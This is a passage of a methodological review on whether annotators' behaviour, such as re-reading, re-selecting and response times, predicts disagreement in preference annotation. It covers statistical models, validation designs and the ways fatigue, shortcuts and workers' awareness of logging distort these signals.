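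Diligence could also explain the link between re-reading and higher agreement. The annotators who didn't re-read probably include some who clicked after a quick glance, and their near-random choices would lower agreement in that group. Re-reading would then be a sign of careful people rather than easy items. Most participants re-read in some of their ten judgements but not in others, so researchers could compare the same person's judgements with and without re-reading. If diligence were the whole explanation, the link should mostly disappear in that comparison.

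De Langis and colleagues suggest that developers could flag annotators as potentially unsure if they re-read repeatedly. Going by these results, a flag for any re-reading would pick out the judgements that other people were more likely to share. A flag for looping would fit the results better, and may be what the researchers meant. Neither flag has been tested as a measure of confidence, because the researchers didn't ask participants how sure they were.

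They did test whether people re-read more when the two responses had similar meanings, and found no relationship. This is only weak evidence that re-reading is unrelated to difficulty, because similar responses can be easy to choose between. For example, if two answers differ only in whether they name Canberra or Sydney as the capital of Australia, the choice is easy for anyone who knows the capital.

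Word coverage may have failed to predict agreement because annotators can skip text for two reasons that have opposite effects on agreement. One response may be obviously worse, in which case others will probably agree, or the annotator may not be paying attention, which should lower agreement. Participants skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, mostly towards the end, which suggests that many had made up their minds before they finished reading.

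### Response times in other annotation tasks

Time predicts disagreement much better in some tasks than it did in PreferRead. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) used conversations in which Khan Academy students explained their mathematical reasoning to a chatbot. Experts judged whether each student had met a given criterion, such as understanding a particular step. Three experts made each of 2,100 decisions and split two to one on 213 of them.

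Because one response time exceeded 24 hours, Burleigh capped each expert's times at that person's 95th percentile. He then measured how far each time was from the same expert's average, and took the median of the three experts' results for each decision. Split decisions took longer than unanimous ones by 0.93 standard deviations, so a random split decision would be slower than a random unanimous one about 74% of the time.

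Two differences between the studies could explain the stronger result. The experts agreed well overall, with kappas from 0.71 to 0.91 for the seven criteria, so their disagreements probably came more from borderline cases than from differences in taste. The drift-diffusion model predicts that time will be most useful in this situation. The experts' median time was also only 4.1 seconds, while PreferRead's participants spent almost a minute and a half reading the responses, so differences in reading speed could more easily hide a few seconds of doubt.

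Burleigh's adjustment for each person's pace must have helped too, because the experts' median times ranged from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds. Combining three people's times also removes noise. If that noise were independent, one expert's time would give an effect of roughly 0.6 standard deviations, still about five times PreferRead's. However, none of the cleaning steps accounts for conversation length, and longer conversations could have been slower to judge and harder to agree on.

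The stated confidence of a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, separated the two groups even better. When it scored the same conversations, its confidence was 1.16 standard deviations lower on the split decisions. A developer may therefore be able to find many contentious items without recording annotators' behaviour.

#### Studies that found no link

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The time between one label and the next was nearly the same whether all three students agreed on a tweet, two agreed or none did.

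The comparison appears to combine all the batches of tweets, which could hide a link between labelling time and disagreement. The students' median time fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, and their agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Even if disputed tweets took longer within every batch, combining the slow early labels with the faster, more often disputed later ones could cancel the difference.

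Working faster doesn't seem to have caused the fall in agreement. The students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth, after their speed had levelled off. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) also found that practice can change speed without changing agreement much. When people labelled texts for social influence a second time, their average time fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes per text, but experts' alpha rose only from 0.383 to 0.405, and non-experts' went from 0.290 to 0.286. Researchers who use time as a sign of doubt should therefore compare judgements from similar stages of the work.

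The Setswana data also contain a large group of tweets with suspiciously high agreement. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, compared with 0.65 when more than a day separated the first and last label. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the difference to fatigue and scheduling, and note that the later batches coincided with university deadlines. But almost perfect agreement would also be likely if the students had worked side by side and talked, which the annotation tool couldn't prevent, although it hid their labels from each other. If they did talk about the labels, agreement on these tweets, a quarter of the total, would be a poor measure of difficulty, and no measure of doubt could predict it well.

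In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) asked 165 crowd workers to classify 20 political texts each. They expected that workers who took longer would agree more often with three PhD students who had classified the same texts. Instead, agreement was 2.6 percentage points lower for each additional ten minutes a worker took (p = 0.060). When they compared only workers who had the same classification task, agreement was 0.3 points higher for each additional ten minutes (p = 0.755). The lower agreement in the first comparison probably arose because some tasks both took longer and were harder.

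The second estimate has a standard error of 0.9 points, so the study rules out an effect much larger than two points per ten minutes. But it tests only whether slower annotators agree less, and doesn't test whether annotators agree less on the texts they spend longer on. Someone who rushes through easy texts and spends longer on hard ones can take the same total time as someone who works at a steady pace. Nakamura and colleagues planned to use the time spent on each text but couldn't recover it because their survey showed the texts in random order.

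#### Very fast and very slow judgements

These studies mostly look for a steady trend, but disagreement may be high both when annotators are very quick and when they are very slow. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two people scored each model response. Their scores were identical or one point apart in 83.85% of cases, and more than two points apart in 8.36%. The large differences often came from annotators who gave several responses the same score after a very brief look, or who took more than 1,000 seconds. The researchers suspected carelessness in the first case and lost concentration in the second.

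If this pattern is common, a linear analysis will underestimate how well time predicts disagreement. Some fast judgements would be easy and others careless, while slow ones could come from either doubt or distraction. A researcher could check for this by dividing each annotator's times into, say, five groups from fastest to slowest and comparing agreement across the groups.

### What eye tracking adds

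*Annotation for annotation* (Tokunaga, Iida and Mitsuda, 2013) used eye tracking to study annotators' reading behaviour more than a decade before De Langis and colleagues, who describe their study as the first that they know of. The earlier study recorded three people as they linked the predicates in 43 Japanese texts, mostly verbs, to their subjects and objects. It timed each decision from the annotator's first look at the predicate until the annotator made the link. All three agreed on 88% of 2,209 links, and agreement was lower for links that took longer on average. The researchers suggested that one annotator's behaviour might therefore reveal which labels were unreliable.

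They soon tested a version of this idea in *Detecting Missing Annotation Disagreement using Eye Gaze Information* (Mitsuda, Iida and Tokunaga, 2013). They took predicates that one annotator had left without a subject and tried to predict whether another annotator had found one. They scored the predictions with the F-score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real disagreements with the share of real disagreements that are flagged.

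| Information used | F-score, first annotator | F-score, second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| None (flag every case) | 0.527 | 0.500 |
| Eye movements | 0.527 | 0.505 |
| The predicate and its part of speech | 0.562 | 0.599 |
| Both | 0.525 | 0.542 |

Mitsuda and colleagues found that eye movements were almost no better than flagging everything, and that adding them to information about the predicate made the predictions worse. For one of the two annotators, however, combining both kinds of information gave more accurate results among the few cases where the model's confidence was highest. Overall, which word the annotator was judging was more informative than how the annotator had looked at it. A behavioural signal is worth recording only if it improves on predictions made from the item alone.

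#### Signs of doubt that don't predict disagreement

*Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze* (Alaçam, Hoeken and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of uncertainty and disagreement. It reanalyses eye movements from *Eyes Don’t Lie* (Alacam, Hoeken and Zarrieß), in which 43 people read 90 German sentences about women, rated how hateful each one was from 1 to 7, and then rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

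When people were less confident, their eyes had stopped on the text and moved back to earlier words more often. These movements came before either rating, so the confidence question can't have caused them. This is better evidence that re-reading reflects doubt than anything in PreferRead, but the movements were within a single sentence, not between two responses.

The same eye movements did not predict disagreement. Alaçam and colleagues measured how far each person's rating was from the average of everyone else's, and no eye-movement measure was significantly related to that distance. They found this unsurprising because readers don't know how others will rate a sentence.

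Their data suggest a simpler explanation, that confidence was hardly related to disagreement either. The researchers grouped the ratings by whether confidence was high or low and whether the rating was close to or far from other people's. Of the 2,018 high-confidence ratings, 881 (44%) were far from the average, as were 570 (42%) of the 1,345 low-confidence ratings. Even a perfect measure of confidence would therefore barely have helped to predict which ratings differed from the rest.

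The rating scale may partly explain this. An unsure annotator might choose 4, the middle of the scale, which is rarely very far from the average. An annotator who is certain that a sentence is extremely hateful will choose 7, which may be far from it. In preference annotation, when annotators must pick one of two responses, there is no middle option, so doubt is more likely to lead to different choices. If they can call a tie or say that one response is only slightly better, some unsure annotators may again choose the middle.

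## How should the link between a signal and agreement be tested?

Gooding and colleagues tested their signal with a mixed-effects model, de Langis and colleagues used t-tests and chi-square tests, and Burleigh compared average times on split and unanimous decisions. The choice of method affects what a result means and how much to trust it, as does the choice of outcome, which is easy to overlook.

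### Choosing an outcome

Suppose Ana, Ben and a third annotator, Cleo, each choose between responses A and B. Either all three agree or one is outvoted. The table gives the usual outcome measures for both cases.

| Outcome | All three choose A | Ana and Ben choose A, Cleo chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 3 of 3 pairs | 1 of 3 pairs |
| Agreement with the remaining annotators | 2 of 2 for everyone | 1 of 2 for Ana and Ben, 0 of 2 for Cleo |
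| Spread of labels (entropy) | 0 | 0.918 |

Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of annotators who chose each response. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when annotators split evenly between two options.

All of these measures are coarse because each item has only two possible results, unanimous or split. If half of all annotators would choose A, three random annotators still agree unanimously 25% of the time. If 90% would choose A, the three split 27% of the time. If a dataset had equal numbers of these two kinds of item, and a signal flagged exactly the evenly divided ones, a quarter of the flagged items would still look undisputed, and about a quarter of the disputed items would go unflagged. Five annotators per item would help, because evenly divided items would then look unanimous only 6% of the time, and a four-to-one split could be distinguished from a three-to-two split.

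The best outcome to predict depends on the purpose. A developer who has one annotator's log and wants to know whether to pay for a second opinion should predict that annotator's agreement with the others. Someone looking for contentious items should predict the spread of labels, using one row of data per item.

If annotators can say "slightly better" or "much better", it also helps to separate disagreement about which response is better from disagreement about how much better it is. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) makes a similar separation for emotions in text. It uses entropy to measure how much annotators disagreed about whether an emotion was present, and the average distance between ratings to measure how much those who saw it disagreed about its strength. Entropy varied a lot between emotions, from 0.222 for anger to 0.457 for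 fear, while the average distance hardly varied.

Skipped items need their own category. One of Öhman and colleagues' annotators labelled only 184 of 1,677 passages. That annotator's agreement with a colleague, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.08 when blanks counted as disagreement and 0.39 on the 184 passages alone. The other two annotators also agreed more on those 184 passages, so even 0.39 probably overstates that annotator's agreement.

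### The mixed-effects model, term by term

For a yes-or-no outcome, a suitable model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + βx + u + v

Here p is the probability that an annotator chooses the same response as a randomly chosen colleague. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, and the right-hand side has four terms:

- β₀ sets the level of agreement for a typical annotator on a typical item with no re-selections.
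- x is the number of re-selections, and β is the effect of each one.
- u is the annotator's own baseline, above or below the typical level.
- v is the item's baseline.

The model treats u and v as random draws from bell curves and estimates their widths. If β₀ is 1.1, typical agreement is 75%. If β is −0.3, each re-selection multiplies the odds of agreement by 0.74, so one re-selection lowers agreement from 75% to 69%. On a harder item, where v is −1, the same re-selection lowers it from 52% to 45%.

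Baseline agreement can vary across annotators and items by more than the effect a study is looking for. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) analysed data in which four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, then accepted or rejected their own and each other's labels. A typical annotator accepted a typical label about 90% of the time. They estimated that this would fall to about 76% for an annotator one standard deviation stricter, and to about 78% for an item one standard deviation harder. They also gave each pair of annotators its own baseline, because some pairs consistently accepted each other's labels more than others did. A preference study could do the same to account for annotators with similar tastes. The estimates of how much annotators and pairs vary are rough, because there were only four annotators.

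The pilot seems to have used a linear version of this model, because Gooding and colleagues tested significance with Satterthwaite's method, which corrects for small numbers of annotators and items in linear mixed-effects models. A linear model assumes that its errors follow a bell curve, which is impossible when every outcome is either 0 or 1, and it can predict agreement above 100%. The logistic model avoids both problems. But the two usually give similar answers when agreement is far from 0% and 100%, so using a linear model is probably the least serious of the pilot model's problems.

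#### Annotators who share an outcome

A bigger problem is that an item's annotators share its outcome. If the outcome is whether the item is disputed, it is the same in Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's rows, so counting them as three observations exaggerates the evidence. Giving the item its own baseline doesn't help, because that baseline can explain the outcome perfectly and leave nothing for the signal to explain. Using one row per item, with the signal averaged over its annotators, solves the problem.

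Pairwise outcomes also depend on one another. Suppose three annotators each choose between two responses. If Ana agrees with Ben and disagrees with Cleo, then Ben must disagree with Cleo. The third pair adds no information, so a researcher who uses pairs should resample whole items when estimating a result's uncertainty.

### Ignoring repeated annotators

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured how often a test gives false positives when it treats one person's many judgements as independent. Sixty annotators rated summaries of 100 news articles from four automatic systems and a set of reference summaries, giving 1,500 ratings for coherence and 1,500 for repetition. Steen and Markert fitted a mixed-effects model to the ratings and used it to generate artificial data that kept the variation between annotators and between articles but had no overall differences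 between the systems. Any significant difference between systems in the artificial data was therefore a false positive.

A sound test at the usual 5% significance level gives false positives 5% of the time. When three annotators judged all 100 articles, standard tests gave false positives in about 40% of trials. With 60 annotators, the rate was still about 8%. It fell to 5% only when each annotator judged a single article and the analysis averaged the ratings for each article.

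This happens because annotators prefer different systems. If two of three annotators like one system's style, they will favour it in article after article, and the test will count this one preference as 100 separate pieces of evidence.

The same can happen with a behavioural signal if re-selection is associated with disagreement for some annotators but not others. To account for this, the model has to let the signal's effect vary by annotator (a random slope), as well as giving each annotator a baseline. Steen and Markert included random slopes, but the pilot's formula has only baselines. With just six annotators, its p-value could well be too small, though we can't tell by how much without the data. The problem is probably milder in PreferRead, where 300 people judged ten items each.

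In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalyzed POPQUORN, a dataset of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, and showed how much the annotator term can matter. Their first model had baselines for comments but not for annotators, and raters' age, race and gender had many significant effects. None of these effects remained significant when they added a baseline for each annotator. For raters aged 30 to 34, the coefficient hardly changed, from −0.279 to −0.277, but its standard error rose from 0.042 to 0.150. The first model had treated each rating as independent evidence about age, although the ratings came from only a few hundred people.

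Age is an extreme case because it is constant for each annotator. Re-selection varies from item to item but is also partly a habit, so its standard error is likely to be too small as well, though by less. Researchers who don't want to assume normally distributed baselines can use ordinary regression with standard errors that allow for clustering. *Comparing random effects models, ordinary least squares, or fixed effects with cluster robust standard errors* (Lee and Pustejovsky, 2024) points out that this approach relies on weaker assumptions.

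### Habitual switchers

Some annotators change their top choice often out of habit, while others do so only when an item is hard. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge 100 items. Ana is careful and tries out her choices, while Ben is hasty and rarely changes anything.

| | Items with a re-selection | Agreement without one | Agreement with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 42 of 50 (84%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |
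| Ben | 10 | 54 of 90 (60%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Both together | 60 | 96 of 140 (69%) | 41 of 60 (68%) |

For each annotator, agreement is at least ten percentage points lower after a re-selection. In the combined data the difference almost disappears, because Ana made most of the re-selections and she generally agrees with colleagues more often. *To center or not to center?* (Hamaker and Grasman, 2015) gives a similar example from typing. A person makes more errors when they type faster than usual, but people who type fast on average tend to be more experienced and make fewer errors.

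The remedy is to split the signal into the annotator's average, x̄, and the deviation from it:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β_W(x − x̄) + β_B x̄ + u + v

The within-annotator effect, β_W, shows whether agreement falls when someone re-selects more than they usually do. The between-annotator effect, β_B, shows whether people who re-select a lot agree less in general. If Ana averages two re-selections per item and Ben averages 0.2, an item with one re-selection counts as −1 for Ana and +0.8 for Ben when estimating β_W, because it is below her average and above his.

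Bell, Jones and Fairbrother (2017), in *Understanding and misunderstanding group mean centering*, explain that without this split, the model's single coefficient is a weighted average of the two effects and may describe neither. The split can change a study's conclusion. In *Socially interactive industrial robots*, people's belief in their own ability significantly predicted how absorbed they were in a task, but no longer did once the researchers subtracted each person's average. Even so, *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes models with the split as rare in applied work.

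For annotation data, the model also needs a term for the item's average number of re-selections, because each judgement belongs to an item as well as to a person. *Disaggregating level-specific effects in cross-classified multilevel models* shows that in such data a single coefficient can blend the effects of the individual judgement, the person and the item. If Ana, Ben and Cleo all re-select on the same item, it is probably hard, but if only Ana does, she may just have clicked early. The item average separates these cases. A developer with only one log per item can't calculate it and has to rely on the other two terms.

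The split also needs a reasonable estimate of each person's habits. An annotator who re-selects on 20% of items in the long run could easily re-select on anywhere from zero to four of the first ten, so PreferRead's ten items per person are barely enough.

If annotators judge different items, someone's average may be high only because they were given hard ones. Öhman and colleagues therefore compared each of 76 annotators, who could choose several emotions per text, with the others who had labelled the same texts. Half of the annotators were within about 0.12 labels of the others' average, but one chose almost two more labels per text than the others did. One such person could dominate the result of a raw count.

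A yes-or-no signal can be split in the same way, by subtracting the share of items on which the annotator shows the behaviour. In logistic models the split is only approximate. Statistical Horizons, a company that teaches statistics, notes that the split gives a within-person estimate very close, but not identical, to the one from conditional logistic regression, which compares each person only with themselves. It is sensible to run both and check that the estimates are similar.

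### Association and prediction

A signal can pass all of these tests and still be of little use. Suppose 300 of 1,000 items are disputed, and annotators re-select on 30% of the disputed items and 20% of the others.

| | Disputed | Agreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-selection | 90 | 140 | 230 |
| No re-selection | 210 | 560 | 770 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The odds ratio is (90 × 560) / (140 × 210), or 1.7, and a chi-square test gives p = 0.0006. A paper could fairly report a highly significant association. But if a developer flagged every item with a re-selection, only 39% of the flagged items would be disputed, compared with 30% of all items. The flag would miss 70% of the disputes. Sending all 230 flagged items to an extra annotator would catch 90 disputes, compared with about 69 for 230 random items.

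More data would not improve the flag. With 10,000 items and the same percentages, the p-value would be tiny, but 39% of flagged items would still be disputed.

For a flag to be useful, the odds ratio has to be much larger than most people would guess. Suppose 30% of items were disputed, and annotators changed their top choice on 70% of those and 10% of the others, which gives an odds ratio of 21. Then 75% of flagged items would be disputed, and the flag would miss only 30% of disputes.

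Studies should therefore report both whether a signal's effect is significant and how well the signal separates disputed items from agreed ones. One common measure is the chance that a random disputed item scores higher on the signal than a random agreed one, counting ties as half. In the original example this is 55%, while guessing would give 50%. Another measure is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities of disagreement. Predicting 30% for every item gives an error of 0.210. Predicting 39% for flagged items and 27% for the rest gives 0.2075, an improvement of about 1%.

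### A full test

A signal is worth collecting only if it adds to what a developer already knows about an item. The test should therefore start with a baseline model that uses the length of the texts, the similarity of the outputs and the number of options, then add the signal and measure how much the predictions of agreement improve. The baseline could reasonably also include a language model's confidence, which separated split from unanimous decisions better than response times did in Burleigh's study.

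Baseline features must not come from the labels. Chew and colleagues tried to predict which labels would differ from the consensus, and features such as sentence length and shared vocabulary were almost no help. They then added a variable for whether an item was ambiguous, and the odds of a label differing from the consensus were nine times higher for ambiguous items. But they acknowledge that they derived this variable from the pattern of labels, so although it is useful for understanding the dataset, it can't predict anything about unlabelled items.

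#### Held-out items and annotators

The next step is to fit the model on some of the items and test it on the rest. All the rows for an item have to stay in the same set. If Ana's row for a disputed item is in the training data and Ben's is in the test data, the model has already been trained on the fact that the item is disputed. Its score will look good even if re-selection doesn't help predict disagreement.

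Testing on new annotators is harder because the model has no data on their habits. A researcher can estimate each person's usual re-selection rate from the log of their first few dozen items, without anyone else's labels. The strictest test uses only new annotators' judgements on new items.

Maurer and colleagues' results suggest that performance may drop considerably with different annotators or texts. They looked for features of texts and annotators that affected ratings of harmful language. When they split one dataset's annotators into two similar groups that had rated the same texts, about half of the effects appeared in both. In another dataset, they compared three subsets with different annotators and texts, and no linguistic feature had an effect in more than one subset. The subsets were small, so the analysis may have missed some real effects. Still, a link between re-selection and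 disagreement among six people at one company may well not hold elsewhere.

#### Shuffled signals

A useful control is to shuffle the signal and rerun the whole analysis. The researcher randomly reassigns each annotator's re-selection counts among the items that annotator judged. This preserves each annotator's overall habits but removes the link between the counts and the items. If the model still beats the baseline on held-out items, information about the labels is leaking into the test.

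Repeating the shuffle 1,000 times also gives a p-value that doesn't assume a bell-curve distribution. If only three of the shuffled versions match or beat the real signal, p is about 0.004. Longer items may attract more re-selections, so it is better to shuffle only among items of similar length. Otherwise the real signal could beat the shuffled ones just because it reflects length.

#### Calibration

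A model can rank items correctly and still give misleading probabilities. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often items are disputed, so that, for example, about 40% of the items given a 40% chance of dispute are disputed. To check this, a researcher can group the held-out items by predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with the share of its items that were disputed.

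Developers need calibrated predictions to decide how many extra annotators to pay for. If a model predicts a 70% chance of disagreement for items that annotators dispute 39% of the time, developers will spend too much. Calibration is most likely to fail with new annotators, because a model trained on people who rarely change their top choice will overestimate disagreement among people who change it often.

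#### Sample size

For the invented example, a standard formula gives an estimate of about 700 items for an 80% chance of finding a significant effect. The formula assumes that the items are independent and doesn't account for how many people judged them, so the number needed is probably higher.

Simulation can account for variation between annotators. The researcher chooses plausible values for the signal's effect and for the variation between annotators and items, generates several hundred artificial datasets, runs the planned analysis on each, and counts how often it detects the effect. Repeating this with different numbers of people and items shows which design detects the effect most often for a given budget. Setting the effect to zero gives the false positive rate.

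In Steen and Markert's simulations of summary ratings, the chance of finding a real difference dropped sharply when only a few annotators took part, even with the same number of ratings. Having 50 people judge 60 items each will therefore usually be more informative than having six judge 500 each. They also warn that simulations based on an effect from the same data probably overestimate the chance of success, so it is safer to plan for a smaller effect than the one in a pilot.

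A study of disagreement needs several judgements per item, because disagreement can't be measured from one. This rules out their recommendation to collect one judgement per summary, which they found more efficient than collecting several when comparing summarisation systems.

### Isolating uncertainty

To find out whether a signal reflects doubt, researchers need a measure of doubt that doesn't depend on what other annotators chose.

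#### Asking the same person again

Ana and Ben disagree about the cactus pair, but each would make the same choice next week, whereas an annotator who is guessing would often choose differently. Chew and colleagues also distinguish a person's stable interpretation of an item from momentary noise in their framework. Separating the two requires more than one label from the same person on the same item.

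Suppose Ana and Ben each repeat their own earlier choice 85% of the time but match each other only 65% of the time. If they had the same tastes and disagreed only because of momentary doubt, they would match each other as often as they match themselves. The gap of 20 percentage points therefore reflects stable differences between them.

A researcher could test a signal by asking annotators to judge 200 items on which they had re-selected and 200 on which they hadn't again after a few weeks, with their earlier answers hidden. If they change their answers more often on the first group, re-selection reflects doubt. It may still fail to predict disagreement between annotators if most disagreement in the task is about taste. If re-selection predicts disagreement but not these later changes, it probably reflects something else, such as the number of good options.

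*VariErr NLI* (2024), the dataset that Chew and colleagues analysed, comes close to this design. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained their labels. Two months later, they judged all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. After annotators withdrew the labels they no longer accepted, fewer items had more than one label, so some of the original disagreement came from mistakes.

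Labels differed from the consensus much more often on ambiguous items than on other items, but the odds that annotators would reject their own label were about a third lower on the ambiguous ones. People seem to have stood by their answers where others disagreed. However, they were re-reading their own explanations, which may have persuaded them again, so asking them to choose between the responses afresh would be a stricter test. Annotators also differed widely in how readily they rejected their own labels. Chew and colleagues estimate that someone one standard deviation below average would reject about 2%, and someone one standard deviation above would reject about 21%. The analysis therefore has to compare each annotator with themselves.

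#### Confidence ratings on a subsample

A researcher could ask for confidence on only a random fifth of the items, after the choice, so that annotators can't predict when the question will come. If re-selections become more or less common as the study goes on, compared with a group that never sees the question, the question is affecting behaviour.

Confidence ratings allow two tests. The first checks whether people are less confident than usual on items where they re-select. The second checks whether re-selection still predicts disagreement when the model also includes confidence. If its effect mostly disappears, re-selection probably predicted disagreement because it reflected doubt that people felt. If the effect remains, re-selection may reflect something else, or doubt that a single rating captures poorly.

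People differ in how willing they are to admit uncertainty. In the emotion dataset where Öhman and colleagues compared annotators' habits, people could mark a text as very unclear instead of choosing an emotion. Some never did, and one did for about 12.6% of texts. Raw confidence ratings have the same problem as raw counts of re-selections, and it also helps to split them into each person's average and the deviation from that average.

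#### Items of known difficulty

The most direct approach is to choose items that vary in difficulty by design. In the summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues, the easiest comparisons paired a fairly random output from an early model with a human-written summary. A researcher could mix such pairs with pairs of nearly equal quality and pairs that differ only in style.

| Type of pair | Disagreement between people | Changes when the same person judges again | Re-selections, if they reflect doubt |
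|---|---|---|---|
| One response clearly better | Low | Few | Few |
| Nearly equal in quality | High | Many | Many |
| Equally accurate, one short and one long | High | Few | Few |

The comparison between the last two rows is the most informative. If people re-select more on the nearly equal pairs than on the pairs that differ in length, the signal reflects doubt. If they re-select equally often on both, the signal may reflect how attractive both responses are, or how people read. The total length of the two responses should be the same in all three groups. A pretest should also confirm that people have firm opinions about the short and long versions, since some may not care.

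## When do the signals mislead?

A signal that tracks doubt in a controlled experiment can mislead in everyday work, where annotators hurry, take phone calls, learn shortcuts and sometimes ask a chatbot for the answer. Most logged behaviours have at least two common causes, and often one suggests the annotator was sure while another suggests the opposite.

### Fast choices

An annotator who knows Australia's capital picks Canberra over Sydney within seconds. Someone clicking through the batch for the money would be just as quick. Both logs contain one selection and no re-reading, so both annotators look certain.

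A minimum time per item would remove some careless work, but also some of the best work. Ng, Jaidka and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Behavior Prediction*, used time per task to detect rushing, but found that better-qualified annotators were both faster and more consistent. Han, Maddalena and colleagues (2020), in *Crowd Worker Strategies in Relevance Judgment Tasks*, combined interviews and surveys with logs of how crowd workers judged search results. They found that keyboard shortcuts could speed up the work and so raise workers' hourly pay.

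Attention checks are the usual remedy. In preference annotation, these could be pairs with an obvious winner, mixed in with the rest. Someone who clicks at random has a 50% chance of passing one check, but only a 3% chance of passing five. A careful annotator who gets 98% of them right still has a 10% chance of missing at least one of the five, so a single mistake shouldn't disqualify anyone. Checks also catch only people who are careless throughout, and can't show whether a normally careful annotator rushed a particular item.

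Screening can also be expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares how well people and models decide whether "they" is singular or plural, had to disregard 23 of 41 crowd workers. Paying all 41 anyway raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33, compared with $68.75 for local students.

### Repeated switching

Suppose Cleo selects A, then B, then A again on the second item of her first batch. She may be unsure which is better, she may have gone back to check a date, or she may be learning what the buttons do. PreferRead gives some evidence that careful checking and uncertainty produce similar behavior, since re-reading in loops was associated with less agreement and other re-reading with more.

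Annotators who visit the source text between clicks are probably checking something, while those who move straight from one response to the other probably can't decide between them. This distinction is rough, because people also check things when they are in doubt.

Researchers can deal with exploration by having annotators try out the controls on a few warm-up items and discarding those logs. The Setswana annotators sped up most at the start, so a warm-up could also remove much, but not all, of the effect of practice.

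Warm-up items can influence later judgements. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which people who first saw twenty high-quality documents rated the next 28 about 0.3 points lower on a four-point scale than people who had started with poor ones. Other studies found instead that the first item pulled later ratings towards it. Since the direction of the effect is hard to predict, a warm-up should mix good and bad responses.

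### Long times

A long time on an item can mean that the annotator was thinking hard or had stepped away. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes a test of a logging tool in which 46 workers judged whether statements were true. The median duration was 230 seconds, but the mean was 447. The shortest attempt took 2 seconds and the longest took 4,588, or 76 minutes. If the mean counts each worker once, the longest attempt accounts for more than a fifth of the total time. In Ng and colleagues' data, times for a single task ranged from 5 seconds to almost three hours.

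Slow equipment can add to the problem. In *Methodological considerations for behavioral studies relying on response time outcomes*, McConnell, Finetto and Heise (2024) identify technical shortcomings as a significant source of bias in response times collected through crowdsourcing platforms.

A researcher can subtract the time an annotator spends outside the task's window. This removes time spent reading the news in another tab, but it misses time spent on a phone with the task still open. It also wrongly removes time spent on work for the task, such as looking up whether two medicines interact, so it is better to keep time away as a separate variable than to delete it.

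### Shortcuts, practice and fatigue

Work habits can create or hide a signal. An annotator who searches for "flood" with the browser's search function does the same thing as one who clicks the word to highlight it, but the highlight count stays at zero. The page can detect the shortcut that opens the search box, but not what the annotator types.

Keyboard use can also inflate the number of re-selections. In a standard group of radio buttons, pressing an arrow key selects the next option. An annotator who has chosen A and moves down to D selects B and C on the way, so one change of mind produces three re-selections. Ignoring selections that last less than one second would remove the extra two. Researchers could also record whether each selection came from the mouse or the keyboard.

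Fatigue is harder to correct for because it can change both the log and the labels. Thomas and colleagues analysed several hundred thousand quality ratings of web pages from trained judges at Bing. Within a session, judges spent 0.16 seconds less on each successive rating. If the trend is linear, the fiftieth rating takes about 8 seconds less than the first. Consecutive scores also became more alike, and scores rose by about one point per hour on a 100-point scale.

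The researchers infer that tired judges thought less about each rating and found it easier to assume that a page was adequate. They did not measure effort directly, and they acknowledge that the interface may have made high scores easier to click. But if they are right, tired judges will work faster and agree more, because they give similar scores to everything. An analyst could mistake this pattern for a run of easy items.

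These judges earned an hourly wage, so they had little reason to rush, and the company audited their work. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among less-trained workers with more incentive to work fast. Showing items in a different random order to each annotator, and including each item's position in the session in the model, prevents fatigue from affecting the same items every time, but tired annotators will still miss doubts they would have noticed if they had taken more time.

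### When annotators know what is recorded

Re-selections are easy to fake. An annotator can click B and then A again in a second or two without changing the label. Suppose Ana is unsure about 20 of 100 items, and re-selects on 14 of those and 8 of the others. She was unsure about 64% of the items with a re-selection. Now suppose she hears that the company regards re-selecting as a sign of care, and she adds a pointless re-selection to half of the items that had none. The share falls to 28%, not far above the 20% for all items. If the company instead treats re-selecting as a sign of incompetence, she can decide before she clicks, and the signal disappears.

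Dang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kazai and Zitouni (2016) recorded 160 behavioural features, such as the time between clicks, and used trained judges' behaviour as the standard for detecting poor crowd workers. The judges used an in-house platform and the crowd workers a public one, so the platforms may have caused some of the differences in behaviour.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 44 of whom had noticed language-model answers in their crowdsourced data. Of those 44, 64% treated unusually fast completion as a sign of such answers, and 39% had rejected submissions. Velutharambath and colleagues warn about the ethics of penalising workers on unreliable signals. Workers who expect such penalties have good reason to slow down deliberately.

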